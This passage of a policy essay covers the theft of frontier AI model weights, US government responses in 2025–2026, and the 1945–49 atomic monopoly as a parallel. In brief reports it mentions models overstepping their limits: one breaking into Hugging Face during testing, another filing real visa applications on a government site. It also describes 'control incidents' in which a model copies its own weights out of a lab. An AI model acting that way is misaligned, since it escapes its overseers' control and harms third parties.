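Trump's explanation does not fit risk compensation well. If a long lead had made him feel safe, he could have accepted a 90-day review as a minor setback. Instead he worried that even a voluntary review could endanger the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned similarly in June, when he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI. According to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, Bessent also said that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was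 ahead, "so we have to stay ahead". Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued at a think tank event that even a six-day lead in finding software flaws could matter.

Trump's fear may also have been misplaced, since a pre-release review delays customers' access to a model but does not stop the lab from working on the next one. The developer could run its own tests during the same month.

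### Selling H200 chips to China

The Trump administration cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China on January 13, 2026. Trump had announced the policy on his social network on December 8, writing that it would support American jobs and manufacturing and that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. He added that the deal did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

One version of Sacks' earlier argument against strict controls is that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei instead, giving it the money and experience to compete with American chipmakers.

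Neither Trump nor Sacks mentioned the security of model weights in his argument. Trump's argument was mainly commercial, though his remark about the newer chips suggests he was confident the United States would keep its advantage in hardware. Sacks argued from fear of losing a market. Both arguments could lead to the same policy even if spies could easily get into every lab.

The H200 decision weakens a safeguard that matters more if the labs are insecure, because more chips would help a thief run stolen models. An official who distrusted the labs should have counted this against the decision. The public reasons for the decision don't mention it, which could mean that officials trusted the labs, but it is just as plausible that they did not connect chips with theft.

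The practical effect was small at first. In July, an official told lawmakers that very few of the chips had been exported, according to Duncan in the *Washington Post* analysis *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*.

### Models held back for fear of hackers

The same administration added safeguards in other decisions that year. Around midyear, officials held up the newest American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Duncan wrote that officials feared hackers would get the models and delayed their public release by several weeks.

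The administration did this while the American lead seemed to be shrinking, so fear of falling behind was evidently not strong enough to prevent every delay. British government researchers found that a Chinese model released in June trailed American ones by four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to 10 months the year before. Sacks, by then out of office, complained that proposals for federal approval of frontier models, along with state regulations and bans on data centers, were "how you lose the AI race".

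The hold on new models depended on some security at the labs, because it could keep the models from ordinary criminals but not from a spy agency that could copy the weights. Trust in lab security could therefore support a safeguard as well as weaken one.

Officials were also building a more permanent system. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the June order gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Developers can ask the government whether a model's hacking skills are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests. Developers can then give the government early access and help it choose which trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the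 model first.

In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported on August 5 that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Much of the framework is classified, so the public can't tell whether the government asks about weight security during a review. A review would be a natural time to ask, because an agency that has just found a model unusually good at hacking has an obvious reason to care who might steal it.

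Fear of what AI could do in the wrong hands drove both measures, not doubts about whether the labs could stop a theft. An official who takes hacking seriously may also become less confident in the labs' defenses. But these cases do not refute risk compensation, which concerns what officials do when their trust in lab security rises, because there is no public sign that it had risen. They do show that the administration was willing to add precautions when a danger seemed immediate.

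That willingness had limits. In late July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, Trump was considering new controls while warning against falling behind China, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*. The administration had drafted an order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier AI companies but had not moved it forward, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, which Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed to his view of AI as a contest with China. Two weeks later, he announced an accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms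 have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

### When trust could start to matter

Senator Banks worries about the security of model weights and has pushed for tighter controls on chips. Risk compensation would predict this combination, since people who distrust one protection should want others. But Banks's general suspicion of China is enough to explain both positions.

A better test would be a change in lab security that officials notice. If the government helped a lab reach SL4 or SL5, officials would know about the work because they had paid for it or supplied intelligence, and they could advertise it as an achievement. Companies that wanted fewer reporting rules or more chip sales could then cite the new defenses, which is hard to do while reports place the leading labs at or below SL3.

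Officials might reasonably relax some other safeguards if the labs were actually secure. The risk that officials would become careless is a poor reason to leave the labs insecure. Peltzman never advised against wearing seat belts, and *Give PrEP a chance* makes a similar point about HIV prevention, objecting to the use of risk compensation as a framework for judging preventive medicine. A greater danger is that officials might relax chip controls because they believed a lab had reached SL4 when it was still at SL3, and so lose the backup while the weights were still exposed.

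## Whether governments have plans for stolen weights

If a rival steals a model after officials have relaxed chip controls or other backup measures, the damage depends on how well the government responds. In 2026, American officials often warned about AI theft and began building a system for labs to report incidents, but they have published little about what they would do once a rival had the weights.

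### The 2024 theft scenario

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical American lab whose new model can make long-term plans and run experiments at superhuman speed. The lab decides to stop development for at least a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. Intelligence agencies see signs that foreign governments know about the model and may try to steal it. The lab has spent heavily on security, but not enough to keep out a state, and it has little contact with the agencies beyond workshops and voluntary standards. An insider then helps a foreign power steal the weights. That power uses the model to build stronger ones, and either loses control of them or uses them to attack other countries.

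Wasil and colleagues divide the handling of an emergency into detecting the threat, telling someone with authority, and responding. For another of their scenarios, in which AI research runs out of control inside a lab, they list what the government should do within 48 hours: halt the work, secure the weights and convene experts. They give no such list for theft. They write that the government would have "few options" after a theft, since nobody can take the weights back, and they recommend focusing mostly on prevention. They do call for written emergency plans in general, with triggers, flowcharts and contact details, and for regular drills.

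### What officials could decide in advance

The first sign of a theft may reach either the lab or an intelligence agency. A lab might notice an odd data transfer, while the NSA might intercept foreign officials discussing the model. Each may lack enough evidence alone, and an agency that shares what it knows risks exposing its source. Officials can agree in advance who at each lab may see secret intelligence, how much evidence counts as confirmation and how long labs keep their access logs. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that the usual ways of investigating a break-in work poorly when the target is an AI model. This applies most when someone poisons the training data or imitates the model by querying it. A spy who copies the weights file may leave a trail that investigators can follow in the usual way, if the lab has kept its logs.

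Someone then has to tell the government. Wasil and colleagues describe a staffer who hears of a dangerous model but doesn't know whom to call, or reaches a senior official who doesn't see why it matters. Officials could name one office to receive reports, set a deadline in hours and decide who has the authority to act.

Government testers would next need to learn what the stolen model can do. This is easier than testing a foreign model because the lab still has an identical copy. But the thief can remove the safeguards and train the model further, so the testers need a version without safeguards, and enough time to see how much they can improve it. Labs generally give the government access voluntarily, but an agreement signed beforehand could oblige them to hand over a model after a theft.

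The test results would show which defenses to strengthen first. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the lab can run its own copy on widely used programs and report the flaws to the companies responsible for them. If it is good at biology, companies that make DNA to order may need to improve their screening. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a published model designs pathogens unlike any known ones so that screeners miss the orders. An intelligence service probably wants a model for hacking more than for biological weapons, so software patches would usually come first. Screening becomes more urgent if the thief might leak or sell the weights.

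Officials could also try to deny the thief computing power. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The same should be true of stolen weights. Officials would need to know which chip sales to stop, which cloud companies might be renting computing power to the thief, and whether they can legally cut off a customer on secret evidence. Cutting off chips delays the thief's first use of the model only if it happens while the thief is still setting up. After that, it can only limit how many copies the thief runs.

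Allies use much of the same software and would need the same patches, but telling more governments makes it more likely that the thief learns the theft has been discovered. Officials also have to decide whether to accuse the thief publicly, complain privately or say nothing and keep watching. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the United States announce in advance that it would treat attempts to steal weights as a threat to its national security. China would probably deny a theft. It rejected the accusations of distillation and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used those accusations to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A private warning about the model's dangers could still be useful, since the thief may not know which safety problems the lab had found.

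Finally, officials would have to revise race policy and reconsider decisions that relied on the lead they had before the theft, including those on chip sales, release reviews and talks with the rival. There would be strong pressure to speed up, but the lab would first need to block the thief's access to its next model.

### What Washington has built since 2024

The 2024 paper described rules in President Biden's order on AI safety that required developers of powerful models to tell the government who possessed the weights and how they were protected. For a while after Trump revoked that order, the federal government's formal insight into the labs was more limited than when Wasil and colleagues wrote.

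In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't fine a company that doesn't disclose an incident.

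The charter the Super Intelligence Force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A theft of weights would presumably count as a breach. How the government would respond is less settled. Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that the force's recommendations will reportedly cover how labs report incidents and how Washington should respond.

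Wasil and colleagues had proposed an office that would forecast dangerous capabilities, write emergency plans and alert the president. The force could grow into such an office, but so far it has only a deadline and a report to commission.

The day after the force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while AI agents are being trained or tested. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover "control incidents", in which the AI system is the source of the harm rather than the target, as it is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A model copying its own weights out of the lab would therefore be a control incident, but a spy copying them would not. Labs could still use the recommended drills, severity scores and reporting channels for both.

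Several other federal measures touch on theft:

- The 2025 AI Action Plan asked NIST to help bring AI into the standards and tools of incident-response teams, and called for CISA to update its response playbooks. These passages mainly concern AI systems that fail or come under attack where people use them. They don't settle who would lead after a lab lost its weights.
- Section 6601 of the annual defense act, which tells the NSA to write guidance on preventing theft, leaves open what the government itself would do if a theft succeeded.
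- The Justice Department has a new task force to coordinate cases involving AI, including misuse by foreign states. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that the FBI and the department's National Security Division take part. They could prosecute an insider who helped a thief, but a conviction would not recover the file.
- Companies that signed the September accord with Trump promised to create internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is due to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The promised controls monitor the capabilities and safety of models, and it is unclear whether they extend to guarding the weights.

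CISA, the FBI and the NSA would probably all have a role after a theft. CISA helps victims of hacking, the FBI investigates and the NSA collects foreign intelligence. None of the measures above puts any of them in charge.

### State reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorized access to model weights, or their removal, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A spy agency that quietly runs a stolen model may hurt nobody for months, and during that time the lab would not have to report the theft.

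If a theft did meet the condition and posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. California may pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. The law also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, which might help prevent a theft.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 listed the theft of weights as a safety incident that developers had to report within 72 hours, according to the National Law Review. The bill text from the New York State Senate required only that the theft provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A hostile state's theft of a frontier model's weights would probably have met that test.

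In March 2026 Hochul signed an amended version that brought the law closer to California's. The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same death-or-injury condition, so a lab that would probably have had three days to report a theft under the December version may now have no duty to report it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules, including additional reporting requirements. New York could therefore require reports of thefts that injure nobody.

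Securities law might sometimes close part of the gap. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after judging it material to investors, with a possible delay for national security. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. But public disclosure is a poor substitute for a confidential call to the government, because it could alert the thief to the discovery before officials had prepared any defenses.

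### Rules in Europe and a channel to China

Europe's rules cover theft more directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure those models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, lists the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories commit to a first report within five days, but Meta declined to sign. The code does not specify what the AI Office would do with such a report, or whether it would warn Washington or software companies.

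Britain's AI Security Institute could help assess a stolen model but doesn't regulate labs. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, covered large data centers and required a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours. It could apply to a theft from a British data center, depending on how regulators interpreted it, but not to one from a lab's servers in America. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the London defense institute RUSI, urges the government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to models beyond any developer's control. The paper is about criminals who use published models, but the police would face the same problem if a stolen model leaked.

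In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel suits accidents, when both governments want to contain the damage. After a theft, one government would accuse the other, which would have good reason to deny it. American officials could still use the channel to warn China privately about a stolen model's dangers, if they had already decided how much to reveal.

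### A theft discovered five months late

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese intelligence service copies an American lab's newest model on the day the lab finishes it. Chinese companies are seven months behind the lab, and the service needs two months to get the copy running. The lab keeps its access logs for 90 days.

| Date | What happens | What the lack of a plan costs |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | The thief copies the weights | Nobody has asked the lab to keep its logs longer or search regularly for intruders |
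| March 10 | The thief starts using the model | Officials lose the chance to delay its first use by cutting off computing power |
| April 10 | The lab deletes its logs from the day of the theft | Investigators lose the best evidence of what the thief took and who helped |
| May | Washington approves a chip sale and turns down talks, citing a seven-month lead | Officials make both decisions without considering a possible theft |
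| June 10 | The lab finds signs of the theft | Company lawyers spend two weeks debating whether to tell anyone, since nobody has been hurt |
| June 24 | The lab calls the FBI | Agencies spend four weeks confirming the theft and arguing over who is in charge |
| July 22 | Officials brief the president | Patching and talks with allies begin only now |
| August 10 | Chinese companies match the model on their own | |

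Late discovery causes some of these losses whether or not there is a plan. By June the thief has had three months to look for flaws in American software. Longer log storage and regular searches might have revealed the theft in spring, when cutting off chips could still have limited the thief's work and officials had not yet approved the sale.

If the lab had known whom to call and the agencies had agreed on their roles, officials could have briefed the president by June 17. That would have left 54 days before Chinese companies caught up, instead of the 19 in the table. The software companies could have used the extra five weeks to fix flaws that the lab's copy of the model had found.

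Five weeks matter less if the thief took only that one model, because the American lead on it would end in August anyway. The missing logs could do more lasting damage, because without a record of how the thief got in, the lab can't be sure that it has shut the thief out. If the lab finished a better model in May, as it may have, the thief could have that one too. Officials revising race policy in July would then not know whether the United States was seven months ahead or two.

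### Theft in scenarios and games

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes a scenario in which China steals the leading American lab's weights in February 2027. An AI system monitoring the lab's network detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to the lab's security team. The president orders cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but they do little immediate damage because China has already hardened its data centers. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and the Chinese developers hurry to get the stolen model running.

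In *AI 2027*, the theft is discovered much faster than in the hypothetical case above, but this does not calm anyone. The response is mostly to lock down the lab and retaliate. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose how their characters would behave, so the story is not evidence of what officials would do. It does show what several people who had thought carefully about AI races found plausible.

Games with real players are somewhat better evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants explore possible AI futures. Cybersecurity was repeatedly critical to AI development in the game. Players' international agreements came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of play. If officials behaved similarly, a theft might undo an agreement to slow down, even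 one that both countries wanted.

But these are the impressions of the people who ran the game, and the game was about AI development in general. A more useful exercise would present several teams with the same theft, give only half of them a written plan, and compare how long each team took to warn software companies and whether it chose to speed up AI development.

### Why there may be no plan

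Confidence in lab security would explain why a government has no plan for stolen weights, but people who distrust the labs mostly ask for better protection rather than a plan. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat lab security as a national security responsibility. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Mehta. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights. He proposes a law requiring companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful models. If he is right about China, the government needs a plan for responding to theft as urgently as it needs better defenses.

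The government may have a secret plan. Much of the August framework for reviewing models is classified, and military planners routinely prepare for events that they don't discuss in public. A secret plan could cover retaliation, intelligence work and perhaps talks with allies. It would be less useful for steps that depend on the labs and software companies, whose staff need to know what to do in the first few hours. The questions that Senators Grassley and Banks sent to the labs suggest that senior lawmakers knew of no standard way to report a theft.

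Thin staffing probably contributes. Axios reported in June 2025 that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since Trump took office, and the agency still had an acting director in September 2026. Emergency plans are slow to write and easy to postpone. But staffing can't be the whole explanation, since the same agencies wrote a joint warning about distillation and ten practices for AI agents within six weeks of each other.

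Those two documents suggest what officials were paying attention to. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* describes recommendations to detect suspicious use, subtly alter answers to suspected distillers and share more intelligence. The first two do nothing against a thief who already has the weights, although sharing intelligence might help. In October the agencies turned to AI systems that act without instructions, after several incidents in which models had done so. Distillation and misbehaving models have caused public incidents that officials had to respond to, while nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole an American lab's weights. Officials can neglect weight theft for this reason even if they have no faith in the labs' security.

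Officials may also doubt that they could do anything useful after a theft, and this doubt can justify inaction as easily as confidence that nothing will go wrong. Wasil and colleagues partly share the doubt, which is reasonable about the stolen file itself. It is less convincing about other decisions, because patching software, improving DNA screening and revising an estimate of the lead don't require the thief's cooperation.

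Labs have their own reasons to avoid the subject. A company that helps write a plan for the theft of its model admits that its defenses might fail, which is awkward when it is selling shares or bidding for government contracts. Penalties could also discourage it from reporting a theft. The Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent. If they do, a lab that discovers a theft would have less to fear from calling the government, though it would still have to explain the loss to its investors.

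## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

American officials have relied before on a technological lead that spies were shortening. From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders had to guess how long that would last. Their forecasts and many of the intelligence reports behind them are now public, so historians can compare what officials believed with what the Soviet Union was doing, which nobody can yet do for AI.

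### How long officials expected the monopoly to last

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, gave three different estimates in the autumn of 1945 of how long another country would need to build one. The historian Michael Gordin quotes them in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In September, Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October, he told the House of Representatives that a powerful country would need five to twenty years. In November, he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need close to twenty if they worked in complete secrecy. President Truman thought they would never manage it, according to War on the Rocks.

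Many scientists expected the monopoly to end much sooner, including the Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir, whose forecast Gordin mentioned in a Carnegie Council talk (2010). The CIA's forecasts fell between the scientists' and Groves's. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the agency's forecasts changed.

| Date | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1945 | Irving Langmuir, to Congress | In two and a half years (1948) |
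| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist, to Congress | Perhaps in six years (1951) |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | In 15 to 20 years (1960 to 1965) |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | In five years (1951) |
| October 1946 | The CIA's forerunner | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953 |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
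| July 1948 | CIA, to Truman | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, about ten months before the earliest date the CIA had considered even "remotely possible". The agency's director had given Truman that date, mid-1950, in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948).

American analysts grew more confident as their forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate. When officials circulated a new joint estimate on July 1, 1949, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote in a cover note that reliable intelligence now supported what had been educated guesses. He also called the estimate cautious, because military planners wanted it to assume that the Soviets would solve their problems fairly quickly. On August 24, five days before the test, the CIA repeated the mid-1953 date for a first Soviet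 bomb. Burr (2009), in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, found the same date in a CIA paper written three weeks after the test, when government scientists had already concluded from radioactive dust that the Soviets had exploded a bomb.

### What the long forecasts rested on

Forecasters in 1945 had two precedents. The Americans had built a bomb in three and a half years, and the Germans had failed to build one. Each forecaster placed the Soviet Union somewhere between the two, based on what he knew best. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war rated them highly. Groves, an engineer, thought the industrial work was the hard part, and he doubted that a country so damaged by war could build the necessary plants.

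Groves also based his 20-year forecast on uranium supplies. He had helped the United States and Britain secretly gain control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Because this was classified, he had to defend the forecast to Congress with other arguments, and few people could judge whether the uranium argument was sound. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to make longer, less accurate forecasts.

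The CIA also misjudged the Soviet uranium supply. The best ore available to the United States was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 percent. Analysts therefore assumed that a uranium shortage would hold the Soviets back, even when evidence pointed the other way. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, revealed that the plant was shipping 30 tons of exceptionally pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and calculations suggested that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of the metal a month.

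American analysts thought the Soviets had little uranium ore, an estimate based on prewar geological surveys. In June 1947, rather than raise that estimate, they concluded that the Soviet program was going badly. But the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since at least 1946.

A *Book Review Roundtable* in the Texas National Security Review blames the failure on the exclusion of scientists from intelligence work and on policymakers' trust in Groves. But Steury writes that the CIA analysts who followed the Soviet program were nuclear physicists and engineers, many from the Manhattan Project. Their training may have made them too quick to trust geological data over a spy's report.

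Some forecasts also matched the interests of the services that made them. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs in a war, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which had more to fear from a world of atomic bombers, expected a long wait. According to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), the Air Force came closest to the actual date, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a bomb in the mid- to late 1950s. As with Sacks and the AI lead, it is hard to tell whether the estimate or the policy came first.

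### Whether officials trusted secrecy

Truman trusted secrecy, at least at first. At the Potsdam Conference in July 1945, he told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, without saying what it was. Stalin seemed uninterested. According to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a discussion of Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Truman left convinced that Stalin knew nothing about the bomb. Stalin had in fact known about the American program for longer than Truman had.

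The people who made the detailed forecasts relied on secrecy much less. Most of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists thought individual secrets mattered little. The government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project, on August 12, 1945, and let it include anything a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years.

Groves knew during the war that information was leaking, but according to Gordin, he seems to have left espionage out of his forecasts entirely. Steury writes that the CIA's analysts did consider it but judged that the shortage of good ore would cancel out what the Soviets had gained from spies or from captured German scientists. Their forecasts of a long monopoly rested mainly on beliefs about uranium and industry, which gave them a reason not to worry about theft. American officials who think China's shortage of chips would limit the damage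 from a stolen model reason in much the same way.

### What the spies passed on

Soviet intelligence first heard of British and American interest in a bomb in September 1941, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history by the US Department of Energy. Secrecy gave the Soviets another clue when the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

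Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had settled in Britain, was the most valuable spy. He offered his services to the Soviets in late 1941 and joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1944. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also spied there. None of the three knew about the others. Historians did not identify a fourth Los Alamos spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, until 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

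Fuchs and Hall helped the Soviets most by warning them that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb. Such a bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium is easier to obtain than highly enriched uranium, but in a gun-type bomb it goes off too early and the bomb fizzles. The Soviets learned that they would have to crush the plutonium inward with explosives, a method called implosion. Their first bomb used implosion, and its design was virtually identical to that of the American device tested in New Mexico in July 1945.

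Gordin estimates that the spies delivered about 1,000 pages of useful material, but none of it showed how large the factories had to be. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran both the bomb project and much of Soviet intelligence, feared that the Americans had planted false information, so he had separate laboratories check the material repeatedly. Few of his scientists could see it. They relied on public sources such as the Smyth Report for the general outline of the work, including what kinds of plants to build.

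Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear work, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Department of Energy history says at least 12 to 18 months. In 1994, FAS, an association of scientists concerned with arms control, cited estimates of about two years. Congress's atomic energy committee made a much stronger claim, that Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy "in the history of nations", as Time's *Worse Than Murder* reported.

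If the spies saved the Soviets one to two years, the first Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without them. Espionage therefore shortened a monopoly that would have lasted five or six years by a fifth to a third. It accounts for a quarter to a half of the error in the CIA's mid-1953 forecast, and for at most two of the 16 years by which Groves's 20-year forecast was wrong.

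Most of the CIA's error came from misjudging how fast the Soviets could work without help. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee came closer, forecasting a Soviet bomb by January 1951, about 16 months too late. Espionage alone could explain that error. If officials had known exactly what the spies took, they could have corrected the British forecast, but the CIA's would still have been two to three years too late.

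The physicists whose forecasts came closest may also have been partly lucky. According to Gordin, Groves was right that uranium and industry were the main obstacles to a Soviet bomb, but he did not foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome them, by diverting resources from an impoverished population and seizing factories in Central and Eastern Europe.

American officials could not have known exactly what the spies took. AFSA (1950), the military's codebreaking agency, recorded that the FBI and British intelligence identified Fuchs in August 1949, the month of the Soviet test.

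### Policy during the monopoly

The United States tried to negotiate international control of atomic energy while it was the only country with the bomb. The Baruch Plan, which it presented in June 1946, built on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an earlier American proposal whose drafters assumed that the United States could control the supply of uranium. The plan would have worked in stages, with the Soviets accepting inspections early and the Americans sharing their knowledge only later. The historian Barton Bernstein, in the discussion by Schweber and colleagues, argues that such stages protected and prolonged the monopoly.

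Officials who expected to stay ahead for many years had little reason to offer better terms, so confidence may have made the United States bargain harder. But that confidence probably didn't prevent an agreement. Holloway concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had approached him differently, and Gordin is inclined to agree.

In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which restricted information about nuclear weapons and stopped the United States from sharing it even with Britain. By then the Soviets had the implosion design. The act also made it harder to forecast the Soviet program. In his 1949 cover note, Arneson explained that the United States had worked with British intelligence to estimate Soviet uranium mining and ore stocks, but that the act restricted information about how many bombs the Soviets could make from the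 ore.

Still, Britain was a security risk. Fuchs went on spying after he returned there in 1946, and Donald Maclean, another Soviet agent, was a British liaison to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1947 and 1948.

The executive branch also kept the number of American atomic bombs secret from Congress, and McMahon complained that this made it impossible to set the military budget sensibly.

Forecasts of how long the monopoly would last mattered for the military budget. If it was going to last, the United States could offset the much larger Soviet army with a few bombs, but if it was about to end, the country would need conventional forces, which were more expensive. Truman held down military spending, and in 1949 the United States had about 170 atomic bombs. Worry about cost probably influenced his choices as much as confidence in the monopoly did.

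The monopoly made American leaders feel stronger, but it did not make them reckless, and they did not expect the bomb to solve every problem. Herken (1980) argued in *The Winning Weapon* that it was an illusion in 1946 to think the bomb would decide a war, and many military planners shared his doubts at the time. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman ordered war planners to use only conventional weapons.

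American officials prepared better for detecting a Soviet test than for responding to one. In September 1947, Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, assigned the air force to detect foreign nuclear tests. By the spring of 1949, planes with special filters were regularly collecting dust over the North Pacific. The system had raised 111 false alarms, all from natural causes such as earthquakes, before a flight in early September picked up traces of the Soviet explosion.

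There is little sign of a similar effort to decide what the country would do next. Steury counted about 80 CIA estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet atomic program. The agency's estimate of how a Soviet bomb would affect American security is dated April 6, 1950, more than seven months after the first Soviet test. David Lilienthal, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his journal that it was "bunk" to claim the government had expected the test, and that there was some panic in Washington.

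### The hydrogen bomb and NSC 68

Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23, 1949. Over the next four months, officials and scientists argued about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. Most of the scientists involved opposed it. The physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, supported it, arguing that the United States had to answer the Soviet advance with a larger one of its own. On January 31, 1950, Truman directed the commission to continue its work on the weapon.

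Fuchs confessed to spying four days before Truman's January 1950 decision to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. He had attended a conference on the bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, so the Soviets might have known the American ideas about it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), it is unclear whether his spying affected the January decision, but it definitely influenced Truman's second directive, a secret order to speed up the work, which he had given by early March. This is the closest the record comes to showing how officials respond when they discover a theft.

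In April 1950, officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department finished NSC 68, a secret paper that called for roughly tripling the military budget. Truman did not adopt the program until after North Korea invaded South Korea that June. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later said the war had rescued the paper from the ash heap of history. The budget roughly tripled over the next few years, and the number of American atomic bombs rose to about 435 in 1951 and 830 in 1952.

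The Soviet test may have contributed to the war as well. Burr writes that it emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion, though Gordin notes that historians cannot be sure without access to North Korean archives.

### Whether confidence or its collapse sped up the race

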